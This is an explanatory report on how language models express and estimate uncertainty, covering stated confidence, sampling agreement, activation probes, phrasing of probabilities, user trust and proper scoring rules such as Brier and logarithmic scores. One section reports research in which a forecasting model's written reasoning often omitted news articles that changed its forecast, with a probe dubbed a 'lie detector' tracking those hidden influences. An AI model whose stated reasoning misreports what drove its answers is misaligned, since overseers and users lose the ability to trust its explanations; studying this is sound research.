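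In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic had a model propose an answer and then asked it whether that answer was true. They used the probability it assigned to the token "True", which they called P(True), as an estimate of the probability that the answer was right. Larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions when the questions were suitably formatted. They judged their own answers better when they were shown several of them before judging one.

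Kadavath and colleagues also trained models to predict P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer, before proposing one. P(IK) rose appropriately when the prompt contained a relevant source, but it was poorly calibrated on new kinds of tasks. P(True) could be applied to a claim about the future, such as "the singer will cancel in March", and would then be the probability of the event itself. P(IK), however, should be close to zero for next year's French election regardless of the polls, because nobody knows who will win.

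Token probabilities are also hard to obtain for questions with many possible answers. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) estimates that getting probabilities for 300 airports, whose three-letter codes can each be several tokens long, would take 300 to 900 passes through the model. Most companies that sell access to models give customers the probabilities of only the few most likely tokens.

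### Asking for a number

A prompt can ask for a probability. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, tested whether a model could learn to give a meaningful one. They trained OpenAI's GPT-3 to answer elementary mathematics problems and state its confidence in words or numbers. They chose arithmetic partly because GPT-3 struggled with different problems than people do, so it could not succeed by imitating how people express doubt. GPT-3 was reasonably well calibrated on both the types of problem it was trained on and new ones, and its stated confidence did not just repeat the information in its token probabilities.

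Later models could give a number without special training. *Just Ask for Calibration* (Tian, Mitchell and colleagues, 2023) studied ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Claude, whose developers had trained them on people's ratings of their answers. Earlier studies had suggested that such training badly damages the calibration of token probabilities. On three sets of knowledge questions (TriviaQA, SciQ and TruthfulQA), the probabilities these models wrote were usually better calibrated than their token probabilities, often with half the expected calibration error (ECE).

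However, most of the written confidences fell between 80% and 100%, and most were multiples of five, according to *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026), which summarises the results of Xiong and colleagues (2023) in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* Having the model give several guesses, each with its own probability, reduced the calibration error. A model that has to divide its confidence between Tallinn and Pärnu has less to assign to either one.

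The habit persists in newer models. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, sampled ten answers to each of a large set of mathematics problems from three small reasoning models. Fewer than 5% of the stated confidences were below 50%, and they clustered on the same few high values whether the answer was right or wrong. (Training can change this, though not easily.)

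Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense cite evidence that chat models are more confident in an answer when the conversation presents it as their own than when the user supplies it. The probability a model states can therefore depend partly on the format of the conversation.

For a question about the future, researchers can ask the model directly for the quantity they want, the probability of the event. The forecasting prompt in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* requires a number "UNDER ALL CIRCUMSTANCES", with instructions to use the base rate (how often such events usually happen) if the model can't answer. Researchers need a number for each question to score it. But the reply doesn't show whether the model had evidence about this event or used the base rate.

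### Sampling many answers and measuring agreement

Models usually pick tokens partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. Asking the same question repeatedly can therefore produce different answers, and the share of answers that agree can serve as a measure of confidence. A model asked ten times for the birthplace of Tartu's deputy mayor might answer Tallinn four times, Tartu three times and Pärnu three times, which gives Tallinn 40%. It would answer Paris every time if asked for the capital of France. The method works because invented facts tend to vary between runs more than remembered ones, though a model can also repeat the same mistake ten times.

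Longer answers rarely match word for word, so software has to group them by meaning first. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, describe how a widely used measure called semantic entropy does this. A second model checks whether each of two answers implies the other and, if so, puts them in the same group. If $p_k$ is the share of answers in group $k$, the uncertainty is

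$$U = -\sum_{k} p_k \ln p_k$$

This is zero when all the answers agree. For the three Estonian towns it is 1.09, close to the maximum of 1.10 for three groups.

Agreement between runs doesn't give a usable probability for questions about the future. Suppose a model puts the chance that a concert will be cancelled at 60%, and someone asks it 20 times whether the concert will be cancelled. The correct reply each time is "More likely yes than no", so agreement is 100%, as it would be if the model put the chance at 95%. Agreement shows only which side of 50% the model's estimate is on, and a concertgoer whose tickets break even at a 45% chance of cancellation needs a more precise estimate.

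Asking a model repeatedly for a single choice has the same defect outside forecasting. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* compared two ways of getting a model's probabilities for flight destinations from Indianapolis. When the model was asked repeatedly to name one destination, its answers barely varied at either a low or a high temperature, but it gave a varied distribution when asked once for all the probabilities.

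Agreement between runs also depends on the sampling temperature, which has nothing to do with the event being forecast. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, raised the temperature of a forecasting model from 0.2 to 2.0. The average share of runs that gave the most common answer fell from 66% to 30%. Accuracy stayed at about 37% until the temperature reached 1.6, and the average stated confidence stayed near 50%. Anyone who treated agreement as a probability would therefore get lower probabilities, on average, just by raising the temperature.

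The remedy is to ask for a probability in every run and average the probabilities. Twenty replies of 60% then give 60%.

### Training a probe

A probe like the one Ahdritz and colleagues trained can also estimate confidence. To build one, researchers put thousands of questions with known outcomes to the model, save its activations and mark each answer right or wrong. They then fit weights that turn the activations into a probability. In the simplest design, the activations are averaged over the text into one list of numbers, $\phi$, and the probe computes

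$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot\phi+b)}}$$

where training sets the weights $w$ and the constant $b$. The language model itself does not change.

A probe's performance can depend on its complexity and on the type of question. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) trained probes on 600 examples per subject and found that linear probes were better calibrated than small neural networks, which overfitted the training examples. *Temporal Predictors of Outcome in Reasoning Language Models* (2025) describes earlier work in which activations recorded before a model began its answer helped predict whether it would answer trivia questions correctly, but were less informative for mathematics.

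A probe estimates the chance of whatever its training labels record. If the labels record whether the model's answers were right, the probe estimates the chance that the model is right, even on a question about the future. To estimate the chance of an event itself, a probe would need labels that record whether such events happened. Open questions have neither kind of label. A probe trained on trivia would still produce a number for whether there is life on Europa, but nobody could check whether that number was meaningful.

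### Which method works best on which questions

Wang and Zhang compared 24 methods that need only a model's written output. They used DeepSeek-V3.2, GPT-5-mini and two versions of Qwen3, and four test sets, three of which had questions without fixed answer options. The table gives averages over those three sets for the methods that ask the model about its confidence. Discrimination here is the chance that a right answer gets a higher confidence than a wrong one.

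| What the model gave | ECE, one run | ECE, five runs averaged | Discrimination, one run | Discrimination, five runs averaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One answer and a probability | 0.235 | 0.121 | 72% | 81% |
| Two answers, each with a probability | 0.210 | 0.119 | 75% | 82% |
| Several answers and "none of the above", adding up to 100% | 0.141 | 0.086 | 77% | 83% |
| Doubt in words, which software turned into a number | 0.254 | 0.146 | 70% | 79% |

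Asking the model to spread 100% over several answers and averaging five runs gave the lowest calibration error of all the methods. The best method based on agreement alone reached a discrimination of 78%. The method with the highest discrimination overall repeats the question with instructions to be more or less cautious. It scored only 0.1 points higher than averaging the five distributions, and its calibration error was about twice as high.

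Averaging mainly helps when a model is overconfident. On questions about a passage it could read, GPT-5-mini answered 96% correctly, and the probability it stated in a single run had an expected calibration error (ECE) of only 0.01. Averaging five runs raised the error to 0.11, because an occasional odd answer pulled the confidence well below the accuracy.

On future questions, asking a model for a probability is clearly more accurate than running it several times and using the share of "yes" answers. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* compared a single stated probability with the share from ten runs, using questions from Kalshi, an American prediction market. The stated probabilities of five models had Brier scores from 0.165 (GPT-5) to 0.196 (Llama 4 Scout). Their shares of "yes" answers scored from 0.231 to 0.267, close to the 0.25 that a constant 50% would get. Weighting each answer by the model's confidence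 closed much of the gap, improving GPT-5's score from 0.239 to 0.181.

Part of that gap may come from the prompts, which included current market prices. A model that writes a probability can stay close to the market's 63%, while a model that must answer yes or no has to discard that information. The comparison is still fair for a user who has market prices, but it may exaggerate the gap where there is no market. The calibration results were also less one-sided than the Brier scores, since for Grok 4 and Llama 4 Scout the share of "yes" answers had a slightly lower ECE than the stated probability.

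Shortening, lengthening or rewriting the prompt changed the Brier scores by only about 0.01 at most, and averaging the answers across prompts helped little because they were already similar. Asking separately for the chance of "no" was more useful. If a model gives 62% for "yes" and 44% for "no", the second figure implies 56% for "yes", and the average is 59%. Averaging the two estimates in this way lowered the ECE of four of the five models, which suggests that they are biased towards "yes".

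These results favour averaging several stated distributions on knowledge questions and asking directly for the probability on future questions, when only the model's text is available. How far this holds for the newest models is uncertain. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found no calibration figures in the technical reports of nine model families, including those for GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash.

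### A probe on a forecasting model

People who can run a model on their own computers can also use its activations. In July 2026, Sarfati and colleagues reported training probes on Eternis-Forecaster 8B, an 8-billion-parameter model trained for forecasting. The questions came from OpenForesight, a collection based on news events, and most prompts included a few news articles. One question was where a rapper charged with a terror offence would have his first court hearing. The model had to name a place and give the probability that it was correct.

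If the model answers "Westminster Magistrates' Court, 60%" in this format, then 60% is both its confidence in the answer and the probability that the hearing takes place there. The answer does not show how the other 40% is divided among other courts.

Sarfati and colleagues trained the probe on the model's answers to about 50,000 questions whose outcomes were known. They then tested it on 302 other questions, with ten answers to each, and repeated the exercise with two general-purpose models not trained for their forecasting task.

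| Model | ECE, stated confidence | ECE, probe | Discrimination, stated confidence | Discrimination, probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eternis-Forecaster 8B | 0.093 | 0.044 | 76% | 76% |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 0.287 | 0.054 | 67% | 77% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 0.255 | 0.102 | 69% | 78% |

The forecaster was overconfident mainly when its stated confidence was high. Answers it gave about 93% confidence were right 70% of the time, and those at about 75% were right 44% of the time. The probe did not show this overconfidence, and it remained better calibrated than stated confidence on two sets of questions from other sources. Both methods did much worse on one of those sets, with ECEs of 0.140 for the probe and 0.178 for stated confidence.

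Sarfati and colleagues conclude that the activations contain more information than the model can put into words. The results for the forecaster only partly support that. Its probe was no better than the stated numbers at telling right answers from wrong ones, so the gain was all in calibration. A simple correction learned from the same outcomes, such as reading "93%" as 70%, might have produced much of that gain, but the forecasting comparison used uncorrected numbers. In a separate test on mathematics, they corrected the stated confidence of a model trained for calibration, which brought its ECE to 0.125, slightly better than the probe's 0.143.

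The evidence that the probe captures extra information is stronger for GLM-4.5-Air than for GLM-4.7-Flash. GLM-4.5-Air's probe still discriminated better after the researchers removed responses in which the model had already written a probability during its reasoning. When they removed GLM-4.7-Flash's responses that contained a draft answer, the probe's remaining advantage was small enough that it could have been due to chance.

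### What the written reasoning tells a reader

Forecasting models usually write out their reasoning before they answer, and a user may judge the forecast by how sensible that reasoning looks. Sarfati and colleagues tested how much the forecast depends on the reasoning by making a 32-billion-parameter model answer without it. On 67% of the test questions, this immediate answer matched the one the model most often gave after reasoning.

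The model's answers with and without reasoning differed on a third of the questions. Some of these mismatches may have nothing to do with reasoning, since runs that all include reasoning also disagree with one another. The model's stated confidence was similar with and without reasoning, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points. When the immediate answer was wrong, the model corrected it after reasoning in 4% of cases and gave the same wrong answer in 72%.

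These forecasts were therefore largely fixed by the time the model had processed the question and the articles, so several paragraphs of careful weighing are weak evidence that the weighing produced the forecast. The reasoning could still be true, because a person can also reach a sound judgement quickly and then explain it.

Another experiment tested whether the written reasoning reflects the evidence that affects the forecast. For 354 questions, the researchers removed one news article at a time and reran the 8-billion-parameter forecaster. In 460 cases, removing an article moved the stated probability by more than 5 percentage points. In 107 of those (23%), the written reasoning changed no more than it would between two runs with identical prompts.

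The 23% is rough because each probability was an average of only three runs, so some of the shifts could be chance, and because the researchers measured changes in the reasoning by comparing words and characters. The argument in a trace could be reversed by one sentence while most of the wording stayed the same, or the wording could change completely with no mention of what the missing article had contributed. Still, changes in the forecast and changes in the text were only weakly related across all 1,303 removals (rank correlation 0.22).

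The model was more open about what influenced its answers when the researchers added evidence to the prompt, but it judged that evidence poorly. When they added one fabricated article to each of 489 prompts, the model relied on the false evidence and openly cited it in 81% of cases. In 15%, it mentioned the article but did not rely on it, and in only 2.5% did the article influence the answer without being mentioned.

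When an article changed the forecast but not the reasoning, the probe's output moved in the same direction as the forecast in 78.5% of cases. The researchers call the probe a "lie detector", although a model can leave an influence out of its reasoning without intending to deceive. Few users could run this check, since it needs the model's activations and a trained probe.

A user can still learn from the explanation. If it cites an article, that article probably influenced the forecast, and the user can check whether the article is genuine, which this model was bad at doing. But an explanation that omits an article is poor evidence that the article had no effect. A better way to find out whether a report about the singer's health is driving a 60% forecast is to ask the model several times with and without the report, then compare the average probabilities.

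## Putting the uncertainty into words

A forecast usually reaches the user as a sentence. "I am 70% sure the singer will cancel" and "There is a 70% chance that the singer will cancel" contain the same probability and would get the same Brier score, but people understand them slightly differently. Psychologists have studied how human speakers use such wordings for decades. More recently, researchers have begun to test how language models use them and how users interpret them.

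### "I am 70% sure" and "there is a 70% chance"

Fox and Ülkümen (2011), in *Distinguishing Two Dimensions of Uncertainty*, argue that ordinary people distinguish epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty without knowing the terms. They cite an experiment in which children aged four to six predicted the colour of a block from a bag by placing trays under an orange door and a green door. Before the experimenter had drawn a block, most children put a tray under each door. Once the experimenter had drawn one and hidden it, most put out a single tray, even though they knew no more about its colour than before.

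English speakers also tend to use different words for the two kinds of uncertainty, according to Ülkümen, Fox and Malle (2016), in *Two Dimensions of Subjective Uncertainty*. They sorted 965 statements of uncertainty from two years of the New York Times by vocabulary. "Chance", "likely" and similar words appeared in 71% of the statements about future events but only 45% of those about past events. The rest, including 29% of the statements about the future, used "sure", "confident" or "certain", so the tendency has many exceptions.

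Listeners notice the difference too. In one study, students read that Colin was "70% sure" he would win a poker tournament, while Shane thought there was "a 70% chance" that he would. They then judged which man was thinking about his own skill and which about the skill of all the players. On ten such items, their answers matched the researchers' predictions an average of 7.8 times, compared with the 5 expected from guessing.

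The wording of a question can also change how people reach their answer. Ülkümen and colleagues asked 299 students whether a friend had worn a cap the day before. The students knew how often the friend wore one and had a vague or clear impression of having seen him in it. Those who filled in "I am __% sure" relied more on the impression, and those who filled in "there is a __% chance" relied more on the friend's habits. Someone who wants a person to use base rates should therefore ask for the chance. It would take a separate test to find out whether the same is true of language models.

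The two sentences about the singer also differ in that one begins with "I am" and the other with "there is". Fox and Ülkümen (2017), in *Comment on Løhre & Teigen (2016)*, separated the effect of this difference from that of "sure" versus "chance" by having 192 people rate eight ways of giving an 80% probability of rain. On a scale from 1 (the speaker's opinion) to 4 (objective fact), "I'd say there is an 80% chance" scored 1.81 and "There is an 80% chance" scored 3.01. Changing "sure" to "chance" had no such effect. It made people slightly more inclined to think the speaker was reasoning from how often similar signs precede rain, by 0.13 points on another four-point scale.

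A model's credibility depends more on whether it says "I" or "there is" than on whether it says "sure" or "chance". "There is a 70% chance" sounds like a measurement, even though the model may have based the number on three news articles. "I'd put the chance at 70%" describes an open outcome equally well and makes clear that the number is the model's estimate.

The sentence "It is uncertain" can be false even when the model saying it is uncertain. In December 2026, for example, the winner of Hungary's April election is known, but a model without a search tool may well be uncertain about it. Developers may still be tempted by the impersonal form, because Løhre and Teigen (2020), in *How to admit uncertainty and still be trusted*, found that people accept uncertainty about the outcome of a decision more readily when decision makers say "It is uncertain" than when they say "I am uncertain".

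### More extreme judgements about things that seem knowable

People's probabilities also depend on whether they think the answer can be known. Tannenbaum, Fox and Ülkümen (2017), in *Judgment Extremity and Accuracy Under Epistemic vs. Aleatory Uncertainty*, asked 150 basketball fans to forecast 28 games in an American college tournament. The fans also rated, on a seven-point scale, the extent to which the result of a game was knowable rather than random. For the same games, each extra point on that scale was associated with a probability 3.7 percentage points further from 50%.

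A small change to the question can have a similar effect. When the researchers told one group of fans that the Chicago Bulls would play the Detroit Pistons on 21 March, the fans gave the Bulls a 72% chance of winning on average. Another group read that the teams would also play in February and April, and gave the Bulls a 63% chance of winning the same March game. The extra dates may have reminded people that results vary from one game to the next, though they contained no information about which team was better.

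Tannenbaum and colleagues describe the process with a formula. If someone judges two competitors to have strengths $s_A$ and $s_B$, the odds that person gives to A are

$$\frac{p}{1-p} = \left(\frac{s_A}{s_B}\right)^{k}$$

where $k$ measures how strongly the person responds to a difference in strength. In one experiment, students first predicted a sequence of letters, which half of them believed had a pattern and half believed was random. They then forecast which of two American cities would be warmer on 1 July. The estimated $k$ was 1.44 after looking for a pattern and 0.97 after guessing at random. If a student rated one city 1.5 times as warm as the other, these values would give it a 64% and a 60% chance. The explanation is less secure than the effect, because the first group did not rate the weather as significantly more knowable than the second group did.

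In these studies, more extreme probabilities tended to improve discrimination but worsen calibration, with no reliable change in the overall Brier score. The danger of extreme probabilities is greater for forecasts if people treat them like quiz questions. Fox and Ülkümen's 2011 chapter cites an experiment in which people claimed complete certainty more than 15 times as often about general knowledge as about upcoming basketball games. Mentioning comparable past cases in a forecast might make its reader more cautious, as the extra dates did, but these experiments tested people making forecasts, not reading them.

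### What readers understand by "likely"

Many people prefer words to percentages, but words are hard to interpret. In a 1964 paper for the US Central Intelligence Agency, the analyst Sherman Kent tied common phrases to ranges of probability. The Actuary's *Communicating Uncertainty* reproduces his scale.

| Phrase | Probability |
|---|---|
| Certain | 100% |
| Almost certain | 87–99% |
| Probable | 63–87% |
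| Chances are about even | 40–60% |
| Probably not | 20–40% |
| Almost certainly not | 2–12% |

Even a reader who knows this scale may not learn enough from a phrase to make a decision. The concertgoer should buy the refundable ticket if the chance of cancellation is above 45%, but "chances are about even" covers chances both above and below 45%, so it doesn't tell them which ticket to buy. Readers who don't know the scale interpret its phrases in their own ways. Ülkümen and colleagues cite studies in which people's interpretation of a "likely" diagnosis depended on how common and how serious the disease was.

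Phrases also differ in whether they draw attention to the reasons for an outcome or the reasons against it. In a 2025 lecture, the psychologist Karl Halvor Teigen described asking people to finish two sentences about oil prices. After "It is possible that oil prices will go up, because", they gave reasons for a rise, such as greater demand. After "It is not quite certain", they gave reasons against one. Teigen (2025) also told people that the oil price had reached a forecast level and asked which of two forecasters had been more right. Two thirds chose the one who had used a positive phrase, although that forecaster had given the lower probability. A model could therefore encourage or discourage a user by its choice of phrase without changing its estimate.

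The confidence people read into a phrase also varies by language. *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) used GPT-5 mini to write answers with different degrees of doubt in seven languages. Between seven and ten people per language then gave the lowest and highest confidence that each answer seemed to express. The average range was 23 percentage points wide in English and 29 in Hindi. Italian and Hindi speakers read more confidence into the most doubtful phrases than English speakers did, and Japanese speakers read less into the most confident ones. The differences between languages are tentative because each had so few readers, but the width of the ranges shows that "probably" doesn't stand for a single number.

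Models don't always use these words as people do. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, collected human interpretations of 115 phrases, with an average of 336 ratings per phrase. They had GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1 answer test questions using such phrases, then converted each phrase to the value people gave it. These values separated right answers from wrong ones better than chance in seven of eight combinations of model and test, but worse than chance for GPT-4o on school mathematics. The researchers attribute the mixed results to models often using words like "possible" with much less doubt than people do.

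Their remedy is to learn a probability for each phrase from how often the model's answers are right when it uses that phrase. If answers containing "possible" turned out right 80% of the time, software would treat "possible" as roughly 80%. This helps a program that processes the answers, but a user who reads "possible" still gives it its ordinary meaning. To help the user, a developer would have to start from the model's estimated probability and choose a phrase that people understand that way.

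### Whether models do better with words or numbers

Some recent experiments suggest that models express doubt better in words than in ratings. Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026), in *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, gave a small model, Qwen3-4B, 300 short stories that left a question open. In one, a pencil was in a red, white or blue box but not the white one, and the model had to say whether it was in the blue one. When the model completed a sentence in its own words, it wrongly sounded certain 14% of the time. When told to say "I don't know" if the story didn't settle the matter, it gave a definite answer 27% of the time. When it had to rate its confidence from 1 to 5, it chose 5 in 80% of cases.

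The 80% figure may overstate the problem. The prompt asked for the model's confidence in "the answer" without first asking for an answer, so a 5 could have meant certainty that the story left the question open. The model also ran with step-by-step reasoning switched off.

Terranova and colleagues found a similar ordering in 23 models with up to 32 billion parameters. On multiple-choice questions, phrases were better calibrated than stated percentages, and token probabilities were better calibrated than both. Wang and Zhang warn that phrases and percentages may both reflect a learned style of communication rather than the model's knowledge.

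These experiments used small and medium-sized models and included no questions about the future, so they don't show which form is better for forecasts. A percentage can help a user make a decision because they can compare it with a threshold like the concertgoer's 45%. But a user given only a number may not know whether 45% is encouraging or a warning. A model can give the number and help the user interpret it by saying, "It could well go ahead, but I'd put the chance of cancellation at about 45%."

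### How far users' trust follows a model's accuracy

Users often trust a model more than its accuracy justifies. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 people questions with a model's answer and explanation, but not the probability the researchers had computed from the model's tokens. They asked the participants how likely each answer was to be right. Participants tended to overestimate accuracy when they saw the models' ordinary explanations. Longer explanations raised their confidence even when the answers were no more accurate.

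The researchers then changed the explanations so that each opened with wording that expressed low, medium or high confidence, matching the model's token probabilities. People's estimates became more accurate, and they got better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The size of the original overestimate may be different in everyday use, because the researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models were unsure. The models answered only 50% to 63% correctly, and participants could not have known that the set was so difficult. The models, GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, are also old.

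More recent evidence suggests that signs of doubt can lower trust in correct and incorrect answers alike. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), people who saw no uncertainty information rated their confidence in their own final answers at 4.25 out of 5. An uncertainty score for the model's whole response lowered this to 4.09, and scores for each relation stated in the response lowered it to 3.96. Participants were more confident when the model was right than when it was wrong, but the scores did not significantly widen that difference. *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reviews a similar finding that hedging made users less willing to accept answers without making their decisions more accurate.

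Users are only partly to blame, because doubt is useful only if the model expresses more of it when it is wrong. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) gives an example in which a model's confidence is well calibrated but separates correct answers from wrong ones imperfectly. To cut the error rate from 25% to 5% by withholding doubtful answers, the developer would have to discard more than half of the correct ones. The model could instead give the doubtful answers with a warning, but users would then have to decide which ones to check.

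### When the probability is itself uncertain

A model might give 50% for a toss of a fair coin and 50% for an election in a country it knows little about. Nothing anyone could realistically learn before the toss will change the coin's 50%, but one good poll could raise the election forecast to 65%. Similarly, with the coin that lands heads either 30% or 70% of the time, a single head raises the chance of another from 50% to 58%.

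People care about this difference even when it shouldn't affect their chance of winning. Fox and Ülkümen's 2011 chapter describes a choice between two urns, one with 50 red and 50 black balls and the other with 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. Most people strongly prefer to bet on the first urn, whichever colour they choose. The preference shrank or vanished when separate groups each priced a bet on only one urn, so it seems to arise largely from comparing the two.

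A strict decision theorist would object that one number is enough for a single decision. Suppose a forecaster believes that the singer's chance of cancelling is equally likely to be 20% or 80%. The average is 50%, so the refundable ticket costs €100 on average, compared with €110 for the ordinary one. The average costs would be the same if the forecaster were sure that the chance was exactly 50%. The user should buy the refundable ticket in both cases, so a second number wouldn't change the decision.

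That argument assumes that the user has to choose now. Suppose instead that the singer's doctor will report next week, that the report will move the forecast to 20% or 80%, and that ticket prices will not change. If the forecast falls to 20%, the user buys the ordinary ticket for €110. If it rises to 80%, the user buys the refundable one, which then costs €40 on average. Waiting therefore brings the expected cost down to

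$$\tfrac{1}{2}\times 110 + \tfrac{1}{2}\times 40 = 75$$

euros, which is €25 less than buying today. If no news could move the forecast from 50% before the concert, waiting would save nothing. The single number "50%" doesn't tell the user which of these situations applies.

The most useful second number describes how far the forecast might move. A consistent forecaster's probability today equals the average of the probabilities he or she expects to give later, as 50% is the average of 20% and 80%, but those later probabilities can be spread narrowly or widely around it. Describing this spread also gives a range a clear meaning. "After the next poll, my estimate will probably be between 40% and 60%" can be checked when the poll appears, whereas "The chance is 40% to 60%" is hard to check because the event will either happen or not.

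Some decisions involve both kinds of doubt. Before the 2011 raid on Osama bin Laden's suspected hideout, President Obama considered it "a 55/45 situation" whether bin Laden was there. He also worried that bad luck might ruin the operation. More surveillance might have reduced the first doubt but could have done little to prevent an equipment failure on the night. People seem to accept this reasoning in others. Løhre and Teigen found that although "I am uncertain" is usually the less welcome phrase, people accepted it as a reason to postpone a decision and gather more information.

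### What an answer about the future can state

A probability is easier to use and to check when the answer also includes some of the following:

- The event and its deadline. "The singer will not perform in Hamburg on 14 March" covers a postponement, while "the singer will cancel" may not.
- The date of the information. A forecast based on news up to December 2025 may be worthless a year later.
- The probability, with wording that makes clear it is the model's estimate.
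- The base rate. If this singer has cancelled one concert in twenty, a forecast of 30% needs a reason, such as the present illness.
- What would change the estimate, and by roughly how much.
- Whether a search now would give the result, or only better evidence.

Showing which step of an argument is weak can also help. Guo and colleagues point out that a confidence score at the end of an answer can't do this, because it reduces the whole chain of reasoning to one number. In a second experiment, they trained a model to insert a written warning as soon as its reasoning became unreliable. Across six sets of factual questions, the share of wrong answers that contained such a warning rose from 38% to 59%. In a forecast, a model might similarly warn that its estimate depends on an unconfirmed report about the singer's health.

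Few answers need every item on the list. Steyvers and colleagues found that length alone raises confidence, which is a good reason to leave out whatever would not affect the user's decision.

### Four illustrative answers

The answers below show how a model could reply in December 2026 to the questions about Tartu, Europa, France and Hungary. The model has no search tool, and its information ends in December 2025. The probabilities and "Candidate A" are invented.

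On the birthplace of Tartu's deputy mayor in 1931:

> I don't know. I have no reliable information about who held the post, so any town I named would be a guess. The National Archives of Estonia may have a record.

A probability would add little here. The model could say "Tartu, 20% sure", but a user who wants a birthplace needs the record.

On life in Europa's ocean:

> Nobody knows yet. I'd put the chance at about 10%, but that depends mostly on how easily life begins, which scientists don't know. NASA's Europa Clipper should reach Jupiter in 2030. It will study whether Europa could support life, but it isn't designed to detect life.

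This answer gives a number only as an option, because decades may pass before anyone can check it. The user also learns that a search today would not settle the question.

On the French presidential election of 2027:

> I think Candidate A has about a 40% chance of winning. My information ends in December 2025, so I haven't seen this year's polls. The leader after the first round has won eight of the eleven direct elections since 1965, but a lead in early polls is much weaker evidence. Current polls could easily move my estimate by 15 points in either direction, so they're worth checking if you're about to make a decision.

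The past results are real, but a base rate drawn from them has to be applied carefully. The 73% figure (eight out of eleven) applies to candidates who have already come first in a national vote, not to candidates who were ahead in the polls more than a year earlier.

On the Hungarian election of April 2026:

> That election took place after my information ends, so I don't know who won, but you can find out with a quick search. In late 2025 the opposition party Tisza led in most independent polls. Based on that alone, I'm about 70% sure that it won.

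"Sure" is the natural word here because the result already exists and the model just doesn't know it. A model with a search tool could name the winner without giving a probability.

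## Scoring answers once the truth is known

Once the singer has performed or cancelled, anyone can compare the outcome with the forecast. But a badly chosen score can reward exaggerated confidence, and even a good one can mislead when an evaluator applies it to a mix of settled facts, such as birthplaces, and future events, such as elections.

### Why an honest probability gets the best Brier score

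Luck can make a good forecast score worse than a bad one. Levy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting*, gives the example of rolling a six with a fair die. The best forecast is one in six, but it never gets a perfect score, and a forecast of 100% beats it whenever a six comes up. Scores therefore mean little until an evaluator averages them over many questions.

A proper scoring rule gives forecasters their best expected score when they report the probability they believe. It is strictly proper if every other report has a worse expected score. In *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, Waghmare and Ziegel (2025) credit Glenn Brier with the first attempt, in 1950, to design a score that a dishonest forecaster couldn't exploit.

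Suppose an event has a chance $q$ of happening and the forecast is $p$. The Brier score is $(1-p)^2$ if the event happens and $p^2$ if it doesn't, so the average cost is

$$q(1-p)^2 + (1-q)p^2 = q(1-q) + (p-q)^2$$

The forecaster can't change $q(1-q)$, and $(p-q)^2$ is zero only for an honest forecast. If the true chance is 70%, reporting 70% gives an average penalty of $0.7 \times 0.09 + 0.3 \times 0.49 = 0.21$. Reporting 90% gives an average penalty of $0.7 \times 0.01 + 0.3 \times 0.81 = 0.25$. The extra 0.04 is the square of the 20-point exaggeration, $0.2^2$. *Generating Probabilities From Numerical Weather Forecasts by Logistic Regression* (2009) uses this squared distance to show that the Brier score is strictly proper.

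The squaring is essential. If the penalty were the plain distance between forecast and outcome, a forecaster who believed an event was 70% likely would expect an average penalty of 0.42 for reporting 70% and only 0.30 for reporting 100%. Forecasters would therefore do best by reporting 0% or 100% whenever they leaned either way. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of the field, lists an equivalent linear score among the improper rules that people still commonly use.

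Some rules are proper but not strictly proper. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) gives the example of marking a forecast only by whether it was on the correct side of a threshold. With the concertgoer's threshold of 45%, forecasts of 46% and 99% would always get the same mark. Such a rule is enough for somebody choosing between those two tickets, but not for a user whose decision has a different threshold.

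### When confident errors cost without limit

The logarithmic score is also strictly proper. It is the negative logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome, so a 90% forecast receives a penalty of $-\ln 0.9 = 0.11$ if the event happens and $-\ln 0.1 = 2.30$ if it doesn't. The table shows the average penalty for several forecasts of an event whose true chance is 70%.

| Forecast | Average Brier score | Average logarithmic score |
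|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 70% | 0.21 | 0.61 |
| 90% | 0.25 | 0.76 |
| 99% | 0.29 | 1.39 |
| 100% | 0.30 | Infinite |

The Brier and logarithmic scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently. If an event has a 70% chance of happening, forecasts of 50% and 90% are equally far off and have the same expected Brier score, but the overconfident 90% forecast has a worse expected logarithmic score. Over many such events, someone who always says 89% will tend to beat someone who always says 50% on the Brier score and lose on the logarithmic score. Waghmare and Ziegel warn that adding more questions won't remove this kind of difference in ranking. Among well-known forecasting platforms, Good Judgment Open uses the Brier score and Metaculus uses the logarithmic score.

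The choice of scoring rule matters most for rare events. *Ranking earthquake forecasts using proper scoring rules* (2021) shows that a forecast of zero gets a better average Brier score than any forecast more than twice the true chance. If a disaster has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening, a forecast of zero therefore scores better than a forecast of 3 in 1,000, though most people would consider zero the more dangerous mistake. The logarithmic score reverses that ranking, because a forecast of zero receives an infinite penalty if the disaster happens.

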